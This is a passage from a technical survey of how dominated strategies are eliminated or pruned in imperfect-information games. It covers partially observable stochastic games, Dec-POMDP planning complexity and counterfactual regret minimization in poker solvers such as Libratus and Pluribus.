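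Ganzfried reports that the program with limits could not solve the five-card version in 8 hours. Deletion would probably help less with larger decks. The arguments for the 22 deletions concern only the highest card and the two lowest, so the number of deletions stays the same as the deck grows. It is 22 of 96 actions with four cards, 22 of 120 with five and 22 of 240 with ten.

Results for four cards may also not carry over to larger decks because, according to Billingham (2018), *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, the four-card game is qualitatively different from the larger ones. Billingham also found that the equilibria form a very complicated structure even with small decks. For five and six cards, Ganzfried turned to approximate methods. The best of them first has each player repeatedly choose a best reply to the others' average past play, then gradually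 adjusts the strategies to reduce what the players could gain by deviating. With the strategies it reached, no player could gain more than 0.0001 chips by deviating.

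## Partially observable stochastic games: deleting while the strategies are built

In the games so far, the analyst could list the strategies or moves before deleting any. If a game runs for many steps and players receive private signals at each one, even a short set of rules can produce more strategies than a computer can store. An algorithm from 2004 therefore deletes strategies while it builds them, before most of them exist.

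A partially observable stochastic game has a finite set of hidden states. At each step, all players choose an action at the same time. The state and the chosen actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state and the players' private signals. Nobody sees the state or anyone else's signals. Each player wants the highest expected total payoff over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. If all players have the same payoffs, the game is a Dec-POMDP (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process).

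The 2004 algorithm's test problem is a cooperative game of this kind. Two radio stations share a channel, and each can store one message. At each step, a station either sends or waits, and messages collide if both send. Both stations get a payoff of 1 if a message gets through and 0 otherwise. After each step, each station gets an unreliable signal about whether there was a collision. Once a station has sent its message, it gets a new one with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the station.

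A plan specifies a first action and then an action for every series of signals that could follow. With two actions and two signals, a plan for three steps contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so there are 2^7 = 128 plans. A plan for *t* steps contains 2^*t* − 1 choices, so the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the horizon and exceeds two billion per station at five steps.

### Building plans from the last step

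Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, combined iterated elimination with dynamic programming, which solves a problem from its last step backwards. Their algorithm starts with plans for the last step, which are single actions, and then repeats two operations:

1. It builds every plan that is one step longer, by choosing a first action and, for each signal that could follow, one of the surviving shorter plans.
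2. It deletes the very weakly dominated plans of one player after another until nobody has any left.

A player with two actions, two signals and *N* surviving plans gets 2*N*² longer plans. Without any deletion, the first operation would eventually produce every plan in the game.

At the last step of the radio game, both actions survive. If both stations have a message, each does better to send when the other waits and to wait when the other sends.

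An analyst comparing plans for the last few steps does not know what state the game will be in when those steps begin or what the other players will do from then on, so the analyst has to judge each plan against every combination of state and other players' behavior. Hansen and colleagues define a player's belief as a probability distribution over these combinations. The algorithm can delete a plan if, for every belief, some other plan does at least as well.

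### The linear program

Write *v*(*q*, *s*, *r*) for a player's expected total payoff from plan *q* if the game is in state *s* and the other players follow the plans *r*. Plan *d* is very weakly dominated if there are weights *p*(*q*) on the player's other plans such that

Σ *p*(*q*) *v*(*q*, *s*, *r*) ≥ *v*(*d*, *s*, *r*) for every state *s* and every combination *r* of the others' remaining plans,

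with the weights adding up to 1 and none below 0. This is the test for a matrix with one column for each pair of *s* and *r*. An equivalent program looks for a belief *b* that justifies keeping *d*:

maximise *ε*

subject to Σ *b*(*s*, *r*) [*v*(*d*, *s*, *r*) − *v*(*q*, *s*, *r*)] ≥ *ε* for every other plan *q*,

with the sum over all pairs and the probabilities *b*(*s*, *r*) adding up to 1 and none below 0. If the maximum is 0 or less, no belief makes *d* strictly better than all the other plans, and the algorithm deletes it.

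Here is a small example with two hidden states and two plans, *c* and *e*, for the other player:

| | State 1, *c* | State 2, *c* | State 1, *e* | State 2, *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **y** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **z** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At first, z survives because it is the best plan in state 2 against *e*. Deleting the other player's *e* removes the last two columns. An equal mix of x and y then earns 2 in both remaining columns, at least as much as z earns, so z can be deleted too.

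The test requires the dominating mixture to do at least as well in every state, even one the game is unlikely to reach. In Ganzfried's coin game, for example, action 2 would survive if the coin were a hidden state, because action 2 is better after heads. The algorithm therefore keeps some plans that no player should use from the game's starting point. In return, it needs the starting probabilities only at the end, so the surviving plans can be reused with any other starting probabilities.

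### Why a short plan takes the longer ones with it

In a symposium paper with the same title, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) prove that this procedure is a form of iterated very weak elimination in the full matrix, although the algorithm never constructs that matrix.

Suppose the algorithm deletes *d*, a plan for the last *k* steps, because some mixture dominates it. In any plan for the whole game that uses *d* after some series of signals, we can replace *d* with the mixture at that point. The mixture does at least as well as *d* whatever state the game is in then and whichever surviving plans the other players have left for the last *k* steps. The earlier steps don't change, so the new strategy does at least as well as the old plan, whatever the others do.

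The new strategy uses a lottery in the middle of the game. Since the players have perfect recall, this strategy is equivalent to a lottery over complete plans by Kuhn's theorem. The longer plan is therefore very weakly dominated in the full matrix, and the algorithm can leave out every plan that contains *d*.

In the radio game, deleting two of the eight two-step plans reduces the number of three-step plans from 128 to 2 × 6² = 72 before the algorithm compares any of them.

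### Which equilibria can disappear

Any equilibrium among the surviving plans is an equilibrium of the full game, by the same proof as for matrices. If the players all receive the same payoff, at least one optimal combination of plans also survives, because replacing a deleted plan with its dominating mixture never lowers that payoff. The analyst can then compare the remaining combinations and choose the best for the given starting probabilities.

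If the players' payoffs differ, the algorithm can delete equilibria that one of them would prefer, such as those that rely on player 2's threat in the threat game. As in a matrix game, the order of deletion can also affect which plans remain.

Even if the test required "better" instead of "at least as well", the algorithm could still delete plans that are not strictly dominated in the full matrix. This can happen when part of a plan is strictly dominated but play might never reach that part, as with l in the threat game. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether a similar procedure could delete only strictly or only weakly dominated strategies.

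### Four steps instead of three

Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, list the number of plans per station in the radio game with and without deletion. The third column below is calculated from the rule that *N* plans produce 2*N*² longer ones:

| Steps | All possible plans | Plans built | Plans kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
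| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 800 | 300 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 180,000 | out of memory |

At four steps, the algorithm keeps less than 1% of all possible plans. Most of this reduction comes from the earlier deletions, which cut the number of plans from 32,768 to 800 before the algorithm tests any four-step plan. If both stations start with a message, the best pair of plans has an expected total payoff of 3.89, out of a possible 4.

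However, deletion extended the horizon by only one step. With 2 GB of memory, the algorithm could finish four steps, while a program that deleted nothing could finish three.

For five steps, each station has 180,000 plans to test, which makes 32.4 billion pairs. (Seuken and Zilberstein's figure of more than 16 billion counts the choice of first action for only one station.) The game has five states, so the algorithm would need 162 billion payoffs, or about 1.3 terabytes at eight bytes each. The first linear program would have almost 180,000 weights and 900,000 constraints, and the algorithm would solve a linear program for each plan it tests.

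More memory would not help for long, because each further step squares the number of surviving plans. Even if the algorithm deleted 99% of the 180,000 plans, the remaining 1,800 would produce about 6.5 million plans per station for six steps. To keep the number of plans steady, it would have to delete a larger share at every step, but in this game the share it kept rose from 28% at three steps to 38% at four.

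No exact method can avoid this kind of growth in every game. Finding the best plans in a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Unlike NP-complete problems, NEXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. With an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case, as *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) notes.

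### What later algorithms kept

Some later methods kept the deletion of dominated plans but gave up exactness or generality. *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Kumar and Zilberstein, introduces approximations with bounded error that handle problems several orders of magnitude larger. *Planning for Weakly-Coupled Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Guo and Lesser, keeps exact iterated elimination but applies it to games where players affect each other only by occasionally restricting each other's actions. Their algorithm uses this structure to solve much larger games than general exact methods can.

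For cooperative games, heuristic search offered an alternative to dominance tests. The algorithm MAA*, published in 2005, builds joint plans forward from the first step. For each unfinished joint plan, it calculates an upper bound on the total payoff by assuming that the players will learn the true state after the steps already planned. If this bound is below the payoff of a finished joint plan, the search can drop the unfinished one. This method ranks joint plans by a single number, so it does not carry over to games in which players have different payoffs.

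Much of the progress in exact solving since then has come from forward search. MAA* chooses the actions of all players for a whole step at once, so the number of branches grows doubly exponentially. Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, instead chooses one action for one player at a time. Each choice then has a constant number of branches, although the search tree becomes exponentially deep. Together with tighter upper bounds, this made it possible to solve all the hard standard test problems exactly for longer horizons.

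For longer horizons, Koops uses one algorithm to find good plans that depend only on recent signals, and another to calculate an upper bound on what any plan could earn. The gap between the two results limits how far the plans can be from optimal. But even guaranteeing a nearly optimal solution is NEXP-hard in general. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), the exact dynamic program is still exponential in the size of the problem even when the players have a fixed, limited memory.

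### Zero-sum games in 2026

In two-player zero-sum games, the sequence form avoids listing every plan, whose number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, but the game tree still grows exponentially. Over ten steps, a player with two actions and two signals has up to 349,525 information sets.

*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) again works backwards from the last step. Its algorithm tracks the joint probability of the hidden state and both players' past actions and signals. In the calculation, player 1 chooses first and player 2 replies, though in the game itself they act at the same time. Once player 1's choice is fixed, the algorithm can find player 2's best reply separately for each history player 2 may have seen, much as the analyst can treat each opposing type separately in a two-player Bayesian game.

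The algorithm stores a collection of sets Γ, each of which represents one way for player 1 to continue. A set contains vectors *α* of payoffs, one vector for each reply that player 2 might make. At a given point, the value of the game is

max over Γ of Σ min over *α* in Γ of *b_h* · *α*,

where the sum is over player 2's possible histories *h*, and *b_h* lists the probabilities of the state and player 1's history together with *h*.

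The 2004 algorithm would keep a continuation if any belief justified it. Escudie and colleagues test the stored sets only at points that the algorithm has sampled, and discard those that are not the best at any of them. This limits how many sets the algorithm stores, but it may discard a continuation that matters elsewhere. They therefore report how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the result, shown in brackets below. The game is a zero-sum version of the radio problem:

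| Steps | Sequential method (2026) | Earlier simultaneous method (2025) | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 s (0.00) | 17 s (0.00) | 0.5 s (0.00) |
| 4 | 15 s (0.00) | 312 s (0.01) | 4 s (0.00) |
| 5 | 44 s (0.00) | 136 s (0.02) | 51 s (0.01) |
| 7 | 178 s (0.00) | 3,298 s (0.04) | out of memory |
| 10 | 1,377 s (0.05) | out of time | out of memory |

CFR+ is an algorithm that repeatedly plays the game against itself and shifts probability toward moves that would have done better. It was faster up to four steps, but it stores the whole tree, and Escudie and colleagues call their version naive. These times are weak evidence about the cooperative problem, which is harder in general.

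### When play never ends

The 2004 algorithm must start from the last step of a game. Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017), in *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information*, study two-player games that may go on forever, in which player 1 either wins or loses. They call a strategy admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it, and consider only pure strategies.

With hidden information, a player may have no admissible strategy. In a simplified version of one of their examples, player 2 secretly flips a switch at some point, or never does. Player 1 can press a button once, and wins if the switch has already been flipped. Pressing at step 11 wins whenever pressing at step 10 does, and also wins if player 2 flips the switch in between. In the same way, pressing at any step is dominated by pressing later. Never pressing always loses, so it is dominated too, and deleting all dominated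 strategies would leave player 1 with none.

Brenguier and colleagues proved that admissible strategies are guaranteed to exist only for goals of avoiding something forever, where any loss happens at a definite step. If each strategy in a sequence dominates the one before, the sequence has a limit that matches some of its strategies for as many steps as desired. If the limit lost to some opposing strategy at step 50, the strategies that match it up to step 50 would lose too. So the limit is at least as good as every strategy in the sequence. In the button game, the limit is never pressing the button, which loses, but not at any definite step.

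Deciding whether a finite-memory strategy is dominated is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether any admissible strategy exists takes at most doubly exponential time if the opponent sees everything. Brenguier and colleagues also found a method for opponents who see at least as much as the player, but left the general case open.

A player has fewer dominated strategies when the opponent sees more. Suppose player 1 chooses *a* or *b*, player 2 then chooses *x*, *y* or *z*, and player 1 wins if the moves are *ax*, *bx* or *by*. If player 2 cannot see the first move, *b* dominates *a*. If player 2 can see it, player 2 might answer *a* with *x* and *b* with *z*, so *a* is no longer dominated. An analyst can therefore test a strategy as if the opponent saw everything. Any strategy dominated under this test is also dominated in the actual game,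 though the test may miss some dominated strategies.

For games that have no chance moves and end after a fixed number of moves, a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a given strategy is dominated. The similar question for Bayesian games is NP-complete, but there the gains and losses from chance moves have to be averaged. Even without chance moves, it is NP-complete to decide whether any admissible strategy starts with a given move.

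One of their examples also shows why deletion from the last step backwards can miss dominated strategies until late. Player 1 moves twice, player 2 chooses *x*, *y* or *z* without seeing anything, and a 1 marks a win for player 1:

| Player 1's moves | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*, then *a*** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ***a*, then *b*** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ***b*, then *a*** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ***b*, then *b*** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

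After a first move of *a*, neither second move is dominated, because *a* wins against *x* and *b* wins against the other two. But the plan "*a*, then *a*" is dominated by "*b*, then *a*". An algorithm that builds plans backward from the last move has to keep both second moves and can delete "*a*, then *a*" only when it compares full-length plans.

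## Full-size Texas hold'em: dropping bad actions during the solving

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Two-player limit hold'em has about 10^18 positions. Three-player limit hold'em has about 5 × 10^17 information sets, and two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^161.

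Nobody runs a dominance test over a tree of this size. The linear programs that test whole strategies would be exponentially larger than the tree, as Gibson points out. Ganzfried's test for single actions is fast only at a player's last move, and an analyst would have to repeat it trillions of times. *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* (Brown and Sandholm) reports that even the single linear program that solves a two-player zero-sum game was practical only up to about 10^8 positions in 2015.

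Hold'em solvers therefore look for bad actions while they solve the game, and spend less time on actions that have done worse so far.

### Merging cards in Rhode Island hold'em

Before these solvers existed, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm ran iterated elimination on one large poker game, Rhode Island hold'em. Each player gets one private card, and two public cards appear over three betting rounds. The game tree has about 3.1 billion positions, and its sequence form gives a linear program with 91 million rows and 91 million columns. They solved the game and described their method in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* (2007).

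Their program, GameShrink, merges cards that lead to equivalent games. Suits have no rank in poker, so before any public card appears, holding the jack of spades is equivalent to holding the jack of hearts. Merging such cards reduces the 52 possible private cards to 13. The program also looks for equivalent cards in later rounds. Gilpin and Sandholm proved that an equilibrium of the merged game gives an equilibrium of the original if each player plays merged cards the same way.

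Merging deletes no moves, because a player with any jack can still fold, call or raise. It can be combined with elimination, and the paper gives the size of the linear program for each combination:

| | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 91,224,226 | 91,224,226 |
| Elimination only | 89,471,986 | 89,121,538 |
| Merging only | 1,237,238 | 1,237,238 |
| Merging, then elimination | 1,190,443 | 1,181,084 |

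Elimination alone removed about 2% of the program, and merging alone removed almost 99%. GameShrink ran in less than a second, but solving the smallest program took more than seven days and 25 GB of memory.

Suits are interchangeable in Texas hold'em as well, which reduces the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards to 169. But over the whole two-player limit game, merging suits divides the number of information sets by only about 23, from 3.2 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^13. Researchers therefore also grouped hands that are similar but not equivalent into "buckets", and a player using the resulting strategy plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

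This kind of merging is lossy, so an equilibrium of the smaller game may be far from an equilibrium of the real one. Finer buckets do not always give better strategies, although researchers had assumed they would. *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games* (Waugh, 2009) gives counterexamples in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, in which a more accurate abstraction produced a strategy that lost more against a worst-case opponent.

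### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, made much larger games solvable. It plays a game against itself for many rounds and needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets and moves. For every move at every information set, it stores a running total called the regret, which starts at 0. Each round has four steps:

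1. At every information set, the algorithm chooses probabilities for the moves. Moves with positive regret get probabilities in proportion to their regrets, and the others get 0. If no regret is positive, all moves are equally likely.
2. It calculates what the player would earn from each move if they had played to reach the information set and everyone followed the current strategies afterwards. It multiplies this by the probability that chance and the opponents lead there. The result is the move's counterfactual value.
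3. It subtracts the average value under the current probabilities, and adds the difference to the move's regret.
4. It adds the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the probability that the player's own moves lead to the information set.

The algorithm keeps a current strategy, which can change abruptly from one round to the next, and an average strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. If neither player's regret for the whole game exceeds *ε* per round, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by deviating from the average strategies. The bound on regret per round is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

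Kuhn poker shows how CFR handles dominated actions. In the first round, both players choose every move with probability 1/2. Player 2's call with the jack always does worse than folding, so its regret is negative after that round and stays negative. From the second round on, player 2 always folds the jack to a bet.

Player 1's bet with the queen takes longer to disappear because it becomes dominated only once player 2 stops making mistakes. In the first round, player 2 calls with the jack half the time and folds the king half the time, so betting the queen earns half a chip on average, while checking loses a quarter of a chip. If both players update their strategies at the same time, player 1 therefore always bets the queen in the second round. By then player 2 folds every jack and calls with every king, so the bet loses half a chip on average, while checking and then calling breaks even.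 The probability of the bet falls to 3/4 in the third round and 1/3 in the fourth.

### What CFR is proved to avoid

Gibson proved that this happens in general, starting with games in matrix form. Suppose a mixture of other strategies beats strategy *d* by at least *ε* against every opposing play. In each round, the regret of *d* then falls by at least *ε* compared with the average regret of the strategies in that mixture. With payoffs in a range of size Δ and *n* strategies, no regret can exceed Δ√(*nT*) after *T* rounds, so

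regret of *d* ≤ Δ√(*nT*) − *εT*.

The second term grows faster, so the regret of *d* is negative once *T* exceeds Δ²*n*/*ε*². With three strategies, a payoff range of 10 and a margin of 1, that takes at most 300 rounds. The player then stops using *d* permanently, if the algorithm avoids *d* in rounds where no regret is positive. After the opponents drop their dominated strategies, the same argument applies to the strategies that become dominated next.

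Gibson proved that, under two conditions, CFR stops playing iteratively strictly dominated actions in game trees. Gibson uses the broader definition of a dominated action from the section on Kuhn poker, which lets later moves change along with the action.

- **The opponents must keep reaching the information set.** In a fixed share of the rounds, the probability that chance and the opponents lead there must be above some fixed positive number. The same must hold for the actions that have to disappear first. Without this condition, the regrets may stop changing while the player still uses the bad action, because counterfactual values shrink with that probability.
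- **Rounds without positive regret must become rare.** If no move at an information set has positive regret, the algorithm picks moves arbitrarily and may pick a dominated one. The share of rounds in which this happens anywhere in the tree has to approach 0.

The first condition alone guarantees that the regret of a dominated action becomes negative after finitely many rounds and stays negative. If both conditions hold, the share of rounds in which the current strategy uses the action approaches 0, and so does the probability that the average strategy reaches the information set and plays the action.

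Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds, but measured it in three-player limit hold'em with hands grouped into buckets. Information sets without positive regret became steadily rarer, until the algorithm met fewer than one per iteration on average.

A similar theorem covers whole strategies that are iteratively strictly dominated, but only for the current strategy. The average strategy can itself be strictly dominated, as in this game, where both players get the same payoff:

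| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose the players alternate between A against a and B against b. Each gets 2 in every round, and no fixed strategy would have earned more than 1.5 on average, so neither has any regret. But the row player's average strategy is an even mixture of A and B, which earns 1 against either column and is strictly dominated by C, which earns 1.5. Gibson gives a similar example. The problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where the average approaches an equilibrium and no equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy.

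Gibson therefore recommends using the current strategy in games with three or more players, where the average isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium either. The algorithm then doesn't need to store the average, which halves the memory. With two players, the average is still better. In a test on a two-round version of hold'em, the current strategy did not approach an equilibrium.

### Does avoiding dominated actions make a strong player?

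Waugh's thesis had already suggested a reason to expect this. It introduces the domination value of a strategy, which measures how much the strategy could lose through dominated play against a rational opponent. The usual measure, exploitability, is how much the strategy loses to the opponent who exploits it best. In a Leduc hold'em tournament, strategies with a low domination value tended to do well. Waugh argues that this is because most poker programs do not try to exploit their opponents, so they profit only from mistakes their opponents make on their own.

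Gibson cites this result as the motivation for the theorems, and the Kuhn poker tournament described earlier supports it. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranks programs by total winnings and also by repeatedly removing the program with the lowest score. By the second method, the strategy in the Kuhn tournament that avoided iteratively dominated actions tied for first with the three equilibrium strategies.

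For the 2012 competition, Gibson built a program for three-player limit hold'em. Running CFR on the full game would have taken hundreds of petabytes of memory, so the program grouped hands into buckets, with much finer buckets for the most important betting sequences. Gibson measured a sequence's importance by multiplying its frequency in earlier matches by the size of the pot. Only 0.023% of the sequences scored high enough to get the finer buckets. After the last public card, for example, the program used 840,000 buckets for hands in these sequences and 50 for hands in all the others.

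The resulting game had 2.5 billion information sets, and CFR ran on it for 16 days using 48 processors. The program won both three-player events. It also beat the champions of the three previous years by an average of 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

This version used the average strategy. Gibson later ran CFR again on the same abstract game and kept only the current strategy. The average strategy had needed 20 days of solving to win 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the earlier champions. The current strategy did better after five days and used half the memory.

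It is unclear how much of this is due to dominance. The theorems apply to the game with buckets, not to real hold'em, and they assume perfect recall, whereas Gibson's players forget their earlier buckets. Gibson also leaves open whether the current strategy improved faster because it dropped dominated actions sooner. Three-player hold'em is too complex for anyone to list its dominated actions, apart from obvious errors such as folding the best hand.

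### How long elimination by learning can take

Gibson's theorems guarantee that a dominated action eventually disappears, but they don't bound how long this takes when other actions have to disappear first. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) proved in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* that it can take exponentially long for a large family of standard learning algorithms.

George Akerlof's model of a used-car market shows how one elimination can lead to the next. A car is equally likely to be of high, medium or low quality, worth $1,000, $500 or nothing to a buyer and $800, $400 or nothing to its seller. Only sellers know the quality. The average car is worth $500 to a buyer, so buyers stop offering more than $500. Owners of the best cars then leave the market, the average value falls to $250, and buyers stop offering more than that. Owners of medium cars then leave too, and only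 worthless cars remain.

A learner who does not know the game has to discover each of these steps from experience, and earlier experience slows it down. High offers earn good payoffs while the best cars are still on sale, so an algorithm that adds up all past payoffs keeps favouring them after the market has changed. In Kuhn poker, betting the queen had the same advantage from past payoffs after the first round, but it disappeared quickly. In a game with many steps, the delays can multiply. If each step took as long as all the earlier ones together, every further step would double the total time, and 20 steps would take about half a million times as long as the first.

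Wu and colleagues found games in which this kind of growth occurs. To avoid it, they designed an algorithm called Exp3-DH, which gives old payoffs less and less weight, and proved that it eliminates all iteratively dominated actions in a polynomial number of rounds if every player uses it.

The result shows that a guarantee of eventual elimination can be of little practical use. It does not show that CFR is this slow, because Wu and colleagues study games in matrix form where each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action they chose, while standard CFR calculates the value of every action exactly.

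Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, also reduced the influence of early iterations by giving them less weight in the regrets. One of their CFR variants was faster than CFR+, the previous best algorithm, in every game they tested.

### Skipping an action for a while

Standard CFR continues to calculate what an action would have earned even after its probability has fallen to 0, which means going through the entire branch below it. Pruning avoids much of this work.

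The oldest form, partial pruning, works because counterfactual values are multiplied by the opponents' probability of reaching a position. If that probability is 0, the algorithm can skip the player's updates there. In some games this alone makes CFR 30 times as fast. But if the player's own strategy, rather than the opponents', avoids the branch, the algorithm still has to update the player's regrets there.

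The regret-based pruning that Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2015 removes this remaining work too, for a limited time. Suppose an action has regret *R* below 0. In one round, its regret can rise by at most *U* − *L*, where *U* is the highest payoff the player can get after the action and *L* is the lowest payoff they can get anywhere after the information set. The algorithm can therefore skip the branch for

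|*R*| / (*U* − *L*) rounds, rounded down,

because the regret cannot become positive before then. If the regret is −1,000 and the payoffs differ by at most 1, that is 1,000 rounds. Nothing that happens in the branch during this time affects the rest of the tree, because the player never enters it.

After the skipped rounds, the algorithm goes through the branch once. It finds the player's best reply to the opponent's average strategy over those rounds and updates the regrets as if the player had used this reply in all of them, so one visit replaces 1,000.

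In Kuhn poker, the rule correctly keeps player 1's option to check with the queen. After the first round, checking has a regret of −1/8, although it is the better move. The payoffs range from −2 to 2, so the algorithm may skip checking for 1/32 of a round, which rounds down to none. Player 2's call with the jack always loses two chips, the most player 2 can lose. So *U* − *L* is 0, the regret can never rise, and the algorithm can skip the call forever, which is equivalent to deleting it.

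The two forms of pruning differ most when both players avoid most of the tree. If each player has very negative regret for the moves that lead to 90% of the positions, partial pruning still visits 10% of the tree in each round, while regret-based pruning visits about 1%.

Brown and Sandholm measured how much work the algorithms needed to reach a given quality of strategy in Leduc hold'em and in Leduc-5, a larger version with five bet sizes. These are the gains over partial pruning:

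| | Leduc hold'em | Leduc-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **CFR** | 8 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
| **CFR+** | 2 times as fast | about 10 times as fast |

They expect larger gains in games where most actions are bad but nobody knows in advance which ones. Dropping actions would give no gain in a game whose equilibrium uses every action.

### Why skipping can go further than deletion

Deleting an action is permanent and requires an alternative that does at least as well against everything the opponents might do. A solver can temporarily skip an action just because it has done badly against the opponents' strategies so far, and return to it if their play changes.

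A solver can therefore skip actions that would be unsafe to delete. For example, deleting D from the two-by-two game at the end of the section on Kuhn poker creates a false equilibrium. If the solver skips D instead, the regret of D rises as the column player moves toward R, until the solver uses D again.

This matters because few actions are dominated. Far more are undominated but never used in equilibrium, as Ganzfried's counts for Kuhn poker with larger decks showed.

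Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*, proved how much a solver can skip actions that no equilibrium uses. Their best-response pruning calculates the most a player could earn after choosing an action, against the opponent's average strategy over all rounds so far. If that is less than what the player has earned at the information set, the algorithm skips the branch. Suppose the player has earned 1 per round over 10,000 rounds, the best play after the action would have earned 0.5, and *U* − *L* is 10. The total shortfall is 5,000, so the algorithm can skip the branch for 5,000 / 10 = 500 rounds.

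In a two-player zero-sum game, the algorithm eventually skips every action that is not a best response to any of the opponent's equilibrium strategies, except for occasional checks. The checks are needed because the algorithm cannot detect when an action can be dropped permanently. The number of visits to the branch below such an action grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a million rounds need about twice as many visits as a thousand.

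The condition does not cover every action that no equilibrium uses. D in the two-by-two game is an example. One of the column player's equilibrium strategies mixes L and R evenly, and against it D earns 0, the same as U, so the theorem does not guarantee that the solver will drop D.

Best-response pruning also saves memory. The algorithm can discard a branch's regrets as soon as it starts skipping the branch, because it can calculate new ones from the opponent's average strategy when it returns. If an action has become rare enough, the algorithm can also discard the average strategy stored in that branch, with a small loss of accuracy. In Leduc hold'em, the memory needed soon fell by half, and in Leduc-5 it fell to about a seventh.

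Memory was a major obstacle when Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit hold'em with CFR+ in 2015. Brown and Sandholm report that this took nearly 8 million core hours and 262 tebibytes of data, which the solver had to keep compressed on disk. Best-response pruning does not reduce the memory needed at the start, when no action has performed badly yet. Brown and Sandholm suggest starting from the solution of a smaller abstract game so that the solver can skip branches sooner.

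### Libratus, Pluribus and later solvers

Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. It first calculated a strategy for a simplified game with buckets and a limited choice of bet sizes, then refined this strategy during play for the situations that arose. The first stage used a version of CFR that samples part of the tree in each iteration and usually skips actions with very negative regret. Brown and Sandholm report in *Science* that skipping these actions made this stage about three times as fast and allowed a finer abstraction.

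Skipping also reduced a side effect of buckets. A bucket can contain hands that a player would hold at that point only after an earlier mistake. If the solver visits those hands less often, the shared strategy fits the remaining hands better.

Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, used a simpler rule. After an initial period, it skipped actions whose regret was below a fixed, very negative threshold in 95% of iterations. In the other 5% it considered every action, so skipped actions could return. Its solver ran for eight days on one 64-core server with less than 512 GB of memory. With six players, nothing guarantees that the result is close to an equilibrium. To save memory, Pluribus stored a full average strategy only for the first betting round. For later betting rounds it averaged occasional snapshots of the current strategy, a compromise between the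 two strategies that Gibson compared.

CFR+ is harder to combine with pruning because it resets negative regrets to 0 and so loses the record of how long an action can be skipped. The 2015 paper on regret-based pruning avoids this by letting a regret fall below 0 and resetting it only when it starts to rise again. Many of the discounted versions of CFR from 2018 keep negative regrets, so they work with pruning directly.

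CFR and its variants are still standard in 2026, as the comparison with CFR+ in the previous section shows. Recent research on hold'em has focused on better ways to merge hands. Lossless merging shrinks the game too little, so Libratus, Pluribus and DeepStack, another program that beat professionals, all used buckets that ignore how a hand developed in earlier rounds. Newer methods that account for the earlier rounds produce significantly stronger strategies.
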